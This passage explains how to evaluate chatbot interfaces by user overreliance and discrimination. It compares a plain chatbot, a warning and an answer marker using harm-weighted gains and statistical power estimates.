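The warning lowered users' trust in the chatbot without improving their judgment. They accepted 18 wrong answers instead of 25, but they also accepted 15 fewer right ones. Discarding a quarter of the answers they accepted from the plain chatbot at random would have had almost the same effect, leaving about 49 right answers and 19 wrong ones. A company that measured only overreliance would miss the lost right answers and count the warning as a success.

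With the marker, users gave up only two right answers and avoided 13 wrong ones. The measure of discrimination, on which Anna scored 0.5 and Ben 1, is 0.5 plus half the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. It is 0.55 for the plain chatbot, 0.56 with the warning and 0.75 with the marker.

A warning that doesn't improve judgment can still be useful when mistakes do a lot of harm. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, users lose 10 units with the plain chatbot (65 − 75) and 4 with the warning (50 − 54), but gain 27 with the marker (63 − 36). If the harm and benefit are equal, they gain 40 with the plain chatbot, 32 with the warning and 51 with the marker, so the warning leaves them worse off than the plain chatbot.

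One hundred answers per interface would be enough to show that the marker helped, but not to detect small effects. The company would need roughly 1,300 judgments per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 10 points, and more if each person judged many answers, since one person's judgments tend to be alike.

The company should also repeat the test with its next model, because the same user behaviour can have different results when the model's accuracy changes. Suppose the new model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and users accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, users gain about 59 units with the plain chatbot, 46 with the warning and 69 with the marker. The marker still helps, though less than before. The warning slightly reduced users' losses with the old model, but with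 the new one it reduces their gain by about 12 units.
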